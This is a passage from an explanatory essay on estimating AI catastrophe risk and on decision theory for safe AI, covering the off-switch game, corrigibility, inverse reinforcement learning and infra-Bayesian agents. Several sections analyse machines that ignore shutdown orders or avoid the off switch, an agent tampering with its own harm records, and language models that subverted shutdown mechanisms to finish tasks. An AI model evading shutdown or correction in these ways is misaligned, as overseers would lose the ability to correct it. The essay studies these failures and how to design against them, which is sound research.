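The organisers chose participants for their opposing views, so the 250-fold gap at the start does not measure how much experts in general disagree. Much of the gap also reflects disagreement about timing, as the last two rows show. Superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress more than AI experts have. This is evidence against the sceptics' expectation of slow change, but weaker evidence about whether powerful AI would kill people.

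### Separating evidence from ignorance

A single probability does not show how much evidence is behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes reporting the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it and the remaining ignorance. ("P(doom)" is a common name for the probability that AI destroys humanity.)

Lohn's example is a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three faces that nobody has seen. At least one of the six faces has a star, and as many as four could. Lohn calls the lower bound, 1/6, the Belief in a star and the upper bound, 4/6, its Plausibility. Someone who assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones would estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3.

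An expert's view of catastrophe can take the same form, as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is certainty that it will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The table compares two triplets that both give the concerned group's original probability of 0.25.

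| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, Lohn's formula | Probability, ignorance split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

An expert with the first triplet claims to know the odds, while an expert with the second has almost no evidence either way, which a policymaker might respond to by funding research. The last column shows that the second triplet gives 0.25 only by assuming that the missing evidence would resemble the tiny amount available. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes gives 0.50, and the triplet provides no basis for choosing between these rules.

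The sceptical and concerned groups could in principle have the same Belief. If both had a Belief of 0.0005, the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would give a probability of 0.001, while [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would give 0.25. Lohn acknowledges that the groups' stated reasons suggest they differed in Belief, but nobody asked either group for triplets.

For one expert, Belief and Plausibility work much like lower and upper probabilities, but that interpretation can fail when an analyst combines experts who disagree.

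### How combining experts can go wrong

Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to safety, and another assigns 20% and 80%. Neither leaves any weight for ignorance, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. The experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.03, and on safety with weight 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the other weights so they sum to 1, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

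Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the square roots of the experts' matching entries and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| What the other 85% and 80% mean | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.04 | 0.04 |
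| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against catastrophe, shared by both experts | Logarithmic pooling | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The same two opinions can therefore produce a Belief from 3% to 32%. The 4% from Dempster's rule is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats their doubts as separate evidence and adds them. If both doubts come from the same observation, such as the lack of past catastrophes, the rule counts it twice.

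Lohn warns that combining expert opinions can also give paradoxical results. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed this with an example about medical diagnoses, which applies equally well to AI. Suppose one investigator of an AI disaster is 99% sure that the cause was misuse and gives 1% to a software fault. Another is 99% sure that the system had dangerous goals and also gives 1% to a software fault. Under Dempster's rule, a software fault becomes certain, because it is the only explanation that neither investigator ruled out. Yager's rule assigns almost all the weight to ignorance, which is much more sensible here.

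Lohn's most useful recommendation is that policymakers who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. This doesn't require any of the rules above. People have less practice giving such answers than giving probabilities, so the answers may be no more accurate, but they would make it easier to see what the experts disagree about.

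### Whether policymakers should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that these probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters can justify a probability with the frequency of similar events or with a tested theory, but neither exists for extinction by AI. They have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can measure how good they are at judging such a rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that governments owe people reasons they can examine before restricting their actions, and that a guess expressed as a number is not such a reason.

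Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are very hard to test against outcomes. If humanity reached 2100 without a catastrophe, that would favour an estimate of 0.1% over one of 25% by a likelihood ratio of only about four to three.

A common reply is that governments have to act anyway, and their choices imply a view of the risk. As Carlsmith had already written in 2021, actions often express bets about the future even if nobody makes a forecast. But a choice implies much less than an exact probability. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. On expected cost alone, the measure is worth its price if

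probability of catastrophe > price / $10 trillion

A government that rejects a $5 billion measure is acting as if the probability were below 0.05%. Its decision doesn't show whether it puts the probability at 0.04% or zero, and it may have rejected the measure for other reasons.

The formula also supports a second reply, that some actions can be ranked even when the range of probabilities is wide. The $5 billion measure is worth buying at every probability from 0.1% to 25%, so the sceptical and concerned groups could both support it. A $1 trillion measure would be worth buying only if the probability were above 10%, and the groups disagree about whether it is. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. That is reasonable for cheap measures but not for very expensive ones.

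Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense under a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Their objection is strongest against costly restrictions that depend on one disputed estimate. But it also applies to the assumed one-tenth reduction in risk, which may be as hard to justify as the probability of catastrophe.

### Publishing an estimate that others can check

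*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends assigning probabilities to a detailed causal scenario, accounting for links between its steps, and stating the uncertainty. It also proposes an arrangement in which AI developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

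Anyone estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe should define the event exactly, give a date and state which policies they assume. They should list the evidence for and against each step and say which numbers come from judgement. They should also explain how they allowed for ways to survive and paths to catastrophe that their analysis left out.

A report on the four safeguards could give 33% as its central estimate of the probability that all of them fail. It would state the assumptions behind this figure, which are a 50% chance that progress is fast and a failure rate for each safeguard of 0.9 if progress is fast and 0.1 if it is not. It would also include the 6% estimate that results from assuming the safeguards fail independently, and the range of 20% to 46% that results from varying the chance of fast progress from 30% to 70%. A critic could then change any of these assumptions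 and recalculate the estimate.

Researchers should also say how later events would change their estimate. If AI does become extremely powerful, the first safeguard has failed, and the same assumptions give a 66% chance that the other three will fail too. Anyone who still reported 33% at that point would have to explain which assumptions they had changed.

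## AI systems that learn human preferences from a wrong model

Like people reasoning about AI, an AI system reasoning about what people want can use a set of hypotheses that leaves out the truth. This is a problem for a well-known safety proposal to build machines that try to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. The uncertainty is supposed to give the machine a reason to accept correction.

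### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this proposal as a game between a person and a machine. The machine is considering an action but doesn't know how much the person would value it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off. Switching off is worth 0.

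"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the person always judges correctly, waiting for the person's decision is never worse than taking the action immediately or switching off. Waiting is better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad, because it can learn which from the person's decision.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1. If the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, waiting is worth

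0.7 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.05 × 20 = 6.35

The machine therefore waits. But if its designers left the bad case out of its model, it would calculate that acting is worth 10 and waiting only 9.5, because in that model the person can only make things worse, by blocking a good action. The machine would then act, even though the real value of acting is 1.

| Probability the machine gives the bad case | Acting | Waiting, person errs 5% of the time | Waiting, person errs 10% of the time |
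|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 8.98 | 8.45 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 6.35 | 5.7 |

With a 5% error rate, the machine waits as long as it gives the bad case a probability above about 2.6%, so it acts alone if it rules that case out entirely. The middle row shows that overestimating the person's error rate can also be enough to make the machine act alone.

Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty makes the machine more likely to wait but less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. Designers can't use those statistics to detect a case that the machine's beliefs leave out.

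### A sign error that no order can correct

A machine can be uncertain about human preferences and still ignore every correction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1. The machine starts out thinking both equally likely and tries to infer which is true from the person's orders. In one case in ten, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the machine calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. That is more than 1 whether θ is 0 or 1, so the machine takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

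A machine with this error rates the risky action higher whether θ is 0 or 1, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. θ is 1 in half of these cases, and the person then loses 50. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average result is negative whatever the person orders. Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates no benefit from following it.

If the designers hard-code obedience to shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and then shut down any machine that ignored the order, which raises the average result to 0.9. But the machine may avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. Carey considered compensating the machine for whatever reward it would lose by shutting down. This worked when avoiding the switch left the machine slightly worse off and failed when it left the machine slightly better off.

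Carey argues for a shutdown module small enough for engineers to verify, in a machine with no incentive to remove it. The module would then work even if the machine's prior or reward function were wrong. A shutdown button can't be expected to survive every error, but an error that leads someone to press it shouldn't also stop it from working.

### When a machine should follow orders

A machine with a correct model of a person's preferences can do better than one that always obeys, because it can learn from earlier orders to recognise when a new one is mistaken. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates what happens when the model is wrong. In the simulations, the person's preferences depended on several features of each action. A machine whose model lacked some of these features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed.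 A machine whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to at first, but eventually did as well as possible. Designers who are unsure which features matter are therefore better off including too many than too few.

The paper also proposes a kind of predictive check. The machine obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. It then calculates the share of those orders it would have followed if it had acted on the preferences inferred from each order alone. If the model includes the right features, the share should be close to 1. If the share is much lower, the machine keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped machines whose models lacked features and did not make the others perform worse in the long run.

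Carey found a case that this check misses. Suppose the machine's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. Whenever the person orders the good action, the machine records a correct prediction, but when it acts on its own, it always performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the machine passes the check and then never shuts down.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

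Machines can also learn from ordinary behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes someone's actions and infers their reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome. To do this it needs a behavioural model, a rule for how a person with given preferences would act. One common choice is the Boltzmann model:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value includes later rewards, which count for less the further away they are. A person with a high β nearly always picks the best action, and one with a β of zero picks at random.

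Steinhardt and Evans simulated how a model that assumes people are rational apart from random noise would interpret procrastination. In the simulation, Alice wants to finish a paper but puts it off until the last of nine days. After six days, the model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finished it, the model attributed her behavior over all nine days to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. A second model, which allowed for procrastination, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

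Accurate predictions don't guarantee a correct account of someone's values. In another of their examples, a person does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly, and a model with the right goal but a few small errors could do worse. Their hardest case is a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking and the theory that he is addicted could both predict everything he would do in any situation, so more data on his behaviour would not help us choose between them.

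### Which errors are harmless

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out mathematically which errors in the behavioural model a machine can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines when the inferred reward would still lead to the right policy, or rule for choosing actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures how large the errors can be. The table gives their results for the Boltzmann model.

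| What the machine gets wrong | Effect on the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| How noisy the person's choices are | It still ranks all policies correctly |
| The form of the noise, if every action is possible and the best is the most likely | It still identifies the best policy, but may rank the others wrongly |
| How much the person discounts the future, even slightly | It can be badly wrong |
| What the actions lead to, even slightly | It can be badly wrong |
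| How often the person takes each action, even slightly | It can be badly wrong |

A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no errors at all.

Getting the noise level wrong is harmless here because it only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant. Milli and colleagues had found the same for a machine that uses only the orders it receives. But for a machine that also has a prior, the noise level determines how far the orders can outweigh the prior, so an error can change what the machine does. An error can also make a machine stop deferring, as in the off-switch game.

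Errors in the discount factor are more dangerous because large rewards can cancel out under the true factor but not under a slightly wrong one. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.95, so a reward one step later counts for 95% as much. A bonus of $1 million for reaching some state, followed one step later by a charge of $1,052,632, has no effect on their choices. Under a mistaken factor of 0.951, the charge outweighs the bonus by about $1,053. Larger bonuses and charges leave larger gaps, so no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe for every reward function.

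These are worst cases, and real preferences may not contain such enormous pairs. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of the problems, but the designers would then have to be sure they hadn't excluded the real one.

Later work supports the distinction between harmless and harmful errors. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that a wrong noise level only rescales the reward, and that the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch causes very little loss. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the estimation errors, but warns that if people don't choose as the model assumes, the recovered reward may not be theirs.

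Even a correct model of how people choose may leave the machine uncertain about a person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an action that is best under two different goals. Under the true goal it is the only best action, while under the other it ties with a second action. A perfectly rational person would take it every time under the true goal and half the time under the other. If the machine initially considers both goals equally likely, seeing the action once raises the probability of the true goal only to two thirds.

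The machine could try to learn the behavioural model as well, but many combinations of preferences and behavioural models explain the same actions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) therefore trains the machine on tasks for which researchers already know the person's reward. This replaces an assumption about human behaviour with data, which could help the machine infer the preferences of people who procrastinate. The method works only if people behave in new tasks much as they did in the training tasks, and it is hard to see how researchers could label the smoker's real values.

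### Asking a mentor

Another approach is to make the machine act cautiously on whatever it has learned. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It applies maximin to a set of plausible models of the world and can hand a decision to a human mentor. In the off-switch game, the agent asks the mentor because the worst expected value of acting is −20, while the worst expected value of asking is −1 if the mentor errs 5% of the time.

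Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its mentor while asking less and less often. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely ever to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. Both guarantees require the true model to be among the agent's hypotheses. If none of the hypotheses includes the bad case, acting is worth 10 under every one of them, and the agent doesn't ask. The approach also takes up the mentor's time, particularly early on, and the agent misses good options that it considers too risky to try.

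### A limit on harm from the most cautious theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a separate guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives that action too high a probability of harm. To decide which theories are plausible enough, the guardrail ranks them by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones.

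The engineers could apply this to their posteriors after the clean run, which are 0.63 for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, 0.26 for 1 in 100, and 0.11 for hidden failure, where the system fails one deployed task in ten.

| α | Theories kept | Highest chance that the next deployed task fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 0.1 | Both of these and hidden failure | 10% |

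If the company allows a risk of up to 5%, the agent could proceed under the engineers' earlier average of 1.4%, but the guardrail with α = 0.1 would stop it.

The guarantee depends on the prior probability of the true theory. When the data come from the true theory, the chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail always keeps the true theory and never underestimates the risk. If hidden failure is the true theory and has a prior of 0.05, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.0025.

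If hidden failure is not on the list, its prior is zero, and no α is small enough to make the guardrail account for it. With α = 0.0025, the guardrail would report a risk of at most 1% even if the agent were going to fail every deployed task. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the list must include a correct theory, and suggest that partial theories might one day avoid the need for one that describes the whole world correctly. Infra-Bayesianism, in which an AI system plans against a set of possible worlds, is an attempt to relax the same requirement.

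One advantage of the method is that it can block an agent's first attempt to tamper with its own records. Suppose one theory counts all harm that occurs and another counts only harm that the system records. The two theories make the same predictions until someone tampers with the records, so a cautious enough guardrail keeps both. The guardrail can then block the first attempt if the first theory treats tampering as harmful.

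Caution greatly reduced rewards in a simulated game with ten possible actions and up to 25 rounds, in which too large a reward caused an explosion. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the system rarely exploded but earned little. With α close to 1, it allowed frequent explosions. Intermediate values performed much like simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even when the risk of each action is limited, the total risk can be large. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 rounds would be 93%. Limiting overcaution without losing the guarantee is an open problem, and Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor.

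### When people have no preference to report

Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that people may have no view on which is better, even though they don't consider the answers equally good. If they have to choose anyway, they may choose differently the next time. A machine designed on the assumption that everyone has a complete ranking will treat the inconsistency as irrational.

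In the off-switch game, a machine that wrongly assumes a person can rank every option may stop deferring to them. Suppose the person can't compare the options in 20% of choices and picks at random, and makes mistakes in 5% of the rest. The machine would count them as wrong 14% of the time. If it gives the bad case a probability of 0.05, it will defer only when it estimates the error rate to be below about 9.5%, so here it acts alone.

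Benavoli and colleagues would let people say that they cannot compare two options, and let the machine represent incomplete preferences. This adds an important missing possibility to the hypothesis space, but a machine whose model of people is wrong in some other way could still draw the wrong conclusion. When preferences are incomplete, the machine will also sometimes have no basis for choosing and must ask again or leave the decision to the person.

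For shutdown orders, the paper proposes a stricter rule. It cites experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. To prevent this, the rule puts obeying a shutdown order above every task, so that no amount of success can compensate for evading one. The machine then doesn't need a correct estimate of the task's value, but it still needs to recognise the order and understand which actions would evade it. The drawback is that the machine would also have to obey a mistaken or malicious order, however much good it could do by continuing.

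## AI systems that plan against a set of possible worlds

The pessimistic agent and the guardrail require the true model to be on the AI system's list of hypotheses. A system that acts in the real world can hardly meet this requirement, because the world it has to model contains the system itself.

### Why the true world is not on the list

An agent cannot include an exact model of the world among its hypotheses. It has to calculate with each hypothesis, so each must take less computation than the agent as a whole, but an exact model would have to include the agent and everything around it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this problem irreflexivity. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy gave a second reason, which is that an agent that received a prediction of its own next action could do the opposite.

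Other agents cause the same difficulty. If one agent has a perfect model of a second, the second cannot have a perfect model of the first, since that model would contain a perfect model of itself. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to some known class. The strategy that does well against every member of the class may lie outside it, so if Alice plays that strategy, Bob's assumption is false. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, finding a natural class without this flaw is an open problem.

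An agent can sometimes learn a hypothesis without being able to simulate it, as one reader of the irreflexivity argument correctly objected. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns the size of either its largest fully connected group or its largest group with no connections. Both sizes are very hard to compute for large networks, but the agent can tell which one the function returns by asking about a single network in which everything is connected. Such cases are rare, however, and it is very unlikely that anyone could write down a list of hypotheses that is feasible to learn from and also contains an exact description of the universe.

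### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, proposed in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) that an agent should work with incomplete hypotheses. In their theory, infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a credal set that describes only some features of the world, and the agent plans for the worst case within that set.

Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits. The hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0 corresponds to the set of all distributions that make those bits 0 with certainty. The odd-numbered bits can follow any pattern, including ones that no computer could generate. A Bayesian agent could average the distributions in the set, but the resulting single distribution would assign definite probabilities to the odd-numbered bits too. That distribution would also have to be simple enough for the agent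 to compute, so the agent would in effect be certain that the whole sequence is that simple.

The engineers could use a partial hypothesis for their tested agent: "Each session has at least a 90% chance of running without a failure, whatever happened in earlier sessions." This hypothesis is consistent with the hidden library fault, even if nobody has thought of library faults, and with a fault that ruins only the longest tasks in one session out of ten.

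An infra-Bayesian can hold several such hypotheses and give each a prior probability. The value of a plan is then

sum over hypotheses h of P(h) × (lowest expected payoff in h)

Suppose the company assigns 70% probability to the hypothesis that the chance of its agent being unsafe is at most 0.1, and 30% to a hypothesis that allows any value for that chance. With the earlier payoffs, full deployment is worth 0.7 × 7.8 − 0.3 × 12, or $1.86 million. Limited deployment is worth 0.7 × 4.4 − 0.3 × 1, or $2.78 million, so the company deploys to a few customers. Applying maximin to all the distributions at once would have led it to withhold the agent, but the prior over hypotheses limits how much the worst case counts.

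### A predictor that chooses the question

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the difference with a bet. There are two independent questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. A powerful predictor called Omega asks Bob one of them. Bob can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse. He wins 1.1 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong.

Bob is a Bayesian who expects to be right half the time. He calculates that a bet is worth 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1, or 0.05, so he accepts. But Omega can predict both the true answers and Bob's bets, and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would get both questions right only one time in four, so each round is really worth

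1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475

Over 1,000 rounds he expects to win 50 and loses about 475.

As long as Bob assumes that Omega's choice doesn't depend on his bet, no single distribution over that choice would justify refusing to bet. Under any such distribution, one of the two answers to the question he hears has at least an even chance of being right, so betting on that answer looks profitable.

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian and keeps all these distributions in a set. If any of her planned answers is wrong, the set contains a distribution under which Omega asks that question. Her worst-case expected value from betting is therefore −0.475, while refusing is worth 0, so she refuses.

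This result assumes that Omega can foresee everything Ingrid does. If she could flip a coin that Omega couldn't predict, she would be right half the time and win 0.05 a round. Kosoy and Appel's 2020 post excludes this by treating any random number generator as part of the environment, which may be able to read or bias it. Bob would refuse the bet too if he gave up his assumption and put more than about 9.5% probability on Omega choosing against his bets. The bet is therefore a problem for Bayesians whose hypotheses leave out such predictors. Ingrid's advantage is that she doesn't need a theory of how Omega chooses.

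### Updating without abandoning the plan

Updating every distribution in a set separately can make a maximin reasoner abandon a good plan, as it did with the diagnostic light. Kosoy and Appel's post uses an example to show how to avoid this. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two possible worlds and has no probabilities for them. In the matching world, it earns 1 for naming the side that landed and 0 otherwise. In the reversed world, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

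The best plan is to say "tails" every time, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5. Naming the correct side every time guarantees only 0.25. But if the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, "heads" and "tails" each earn 1 in one world and 0 in the other. They have the same worst case, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan.

The infra-Bayesian update stores two extra numbers with each distribution. The weight is the probability the distribution gave to what the agent observed. The offset is the expected payoff from the branches that did not occur, so

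value = offset + weight × expected payoff from here on

In this example, each world gave heads a probability of 0.5, so both weights are 0.5.

| World | Offset | Total if the agent says "heads" | Total if the agent says "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reversed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Worst case | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The totals are the same as those the agent compared before the flip, so it keeps to its plan and says "tails". If the set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every option, and the rule gives the same results as Bayes' rule after rescaling.

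The same method works for the diagnostic script. The company planned to use the machine whatever colour the light showed, earning 3 if the machine was healthy and losing 1 if it was faulty. After a red light, the offset is 1.5 if red means the machine is faulty and −0.5 if red means it is healthy. Using the machine brings the total to 1 in both cases, while refusing leaves the worst total at −0.5, so the company uses the machine as planned.

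One drawback of this consistency is that the offsets depend on payoffs, so two agents with the same evidence but different goals will update differently. Each agent must also work out what payoff it would have received in situations that never arose.

Infra-Bayesianism can also handle some environments that respond to the agent's plans. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which contains $1,000. Kosoy and Appel allow every possible prediction but add a rule that a false one gives the agent infinite reward. A false prediction is then never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the prediction will be right and takes only the closed box. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy acknowledged that this fails in some problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never occurs.

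### Learning with robust bandits

A theory of learning also has to say how quickly an agent's choices improve. Researchers often study this with bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every option. One hypothesis is true, though the learner doesn't know which, and each round has three steps:

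1. The learner chooses an option.
2. An adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that option.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives the reward.

An option's guaranteed value is the lowest expected reward in its set. If V is the highest guaranteed value of any option, then over T rounds

regret = T × V − expected total reward

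Suppose the company can send each task to one of two AI agents. Under the true hypothesis, the first succeeds on at least 90% of its tasks and the second on at least 80%, so V, the best guaranteed success rate, is 0.9. A learner that completes an average of 870 out of 1,000 tasks has a regret of 30. If the second agent completes 95% of its tasks, a learner that always uses the first and completes 900 still has zero regret, because regret is measured against the guaranteed 900. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, defend this undemanding standard by pointing out that in some robust problems with many steps, regret measured against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

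A good learner's total regret after T rounds grows in proportion to √T, so its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the constant is 1, total regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average shortfall falls from 1% to 0.1%.

Appel and Kosoy worked out which collections of hypotheses an agent can learn. They measured how much a learner could lose under hypotheses it can barely distinguish from its current forecast. If this loss shrinks fast enough as the hypotheses get closer to the forecast, and the learner can make good forecasts, then its regret over T rounds grows more slowly than T^c for some c below 1. If the loss shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve such a rate.

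The method produces forecasts through a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the forecast contradicts it. Another bettor profits when the forecast is too optimistic about rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, so no bettor can keep winning forever, which limits the total forecasting error. If the largest possible error in one round is 1, then with 1,000 hypotheses the total error is at most about 12 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are.

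Appel and Kosoy proved a regret bound of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, for robust linear bandits and for reinforcement learning with a finite number of states. The best earlier bound for the reinforcement learning setting grew as T^(2/3). Their algorithm is still too slow to use.

In October 2026, Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak presented a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. In this case, options and outcomes are points inside balls, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome through linear equations. The learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible and scores each option by its worst reward, with a penalty for outcomes outside the region. It plays the best-scoring option until the results fall too far outside the region, then enlarges the region and chooses again. It needs few enlargements,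 so regret is again of order √T, which is optimal apart from logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak had first proved a bound of T^(2/3), which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved to √T.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means almost all computer scientists expect it to have no efficient general solution. For example, it becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape made by all probability distributions over a finite list) instead of a ball. Even finding the best option when the true hypothesis is known is then hard. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best option is easy but learning is still hard. Useful infra-Bayesian systems will therefore need hypotheses with a convenient structure, which may not be the ones that describe the world best.

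### An experiment with traps

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In their main experiment, an agent chooses repeatedly between two options. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the option that more often gives a reward also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000.

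Both kinds of agent had an ordinary prior over which option gives the higher reward. The Bayesian agents also had a prior probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse of the two cases.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
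| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here means how much less reward an agent gets than one that knows the true world and follows the best policy for it, which is a stricter standard than in robust bandits. In a safe world, each time the infra-Bayesian agent chooses the lower-reward option it adds 0.4 to its regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that it chose that option 99 times.

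The third row depends on a very bad prior. The reported figures imply that each use of the trap costs 9.6 on average. If p is the probability that the world is risky, the better-paying option is worth choosing only when

0.4 × (1 − p) > 9.6 × p

which means when p is below 4%. A Bayesian who initially gave risky worlds 5% would therefore avoid the better-paying option once it knew which one that was. It would also pay about the same price as the infra-Bayesian agent in safe worlds. In this experiment, worst-case planning had much the same effect as a moderately pessimistic prior. Its advantage is that the designers did not have to choose the number, which matters most when they have no good basis for choosing one.

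In another test by Aryal and colleagues, the infra-Bayesian agent knows only that one option gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities may change every round. It always chooses the second option, which guarantees a probability of at least 0.4, even if the first keeps giving more reward. This caution is sensible against an opponent who manipulates the probabilities, but it loses reward if they are stable and the first option is better. The Bayesian agents in this test were certain of one extreme case, and Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would make the same choice as the infra-Bayesian one.

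These are toy problems with two options, a short list of hypotheses, and no consequences that carry over from one round to the next. Aryal and colleagues leave large hypothesis spaces and multi-step decisions to future work.

### Wrong sets and irreversible mistakes

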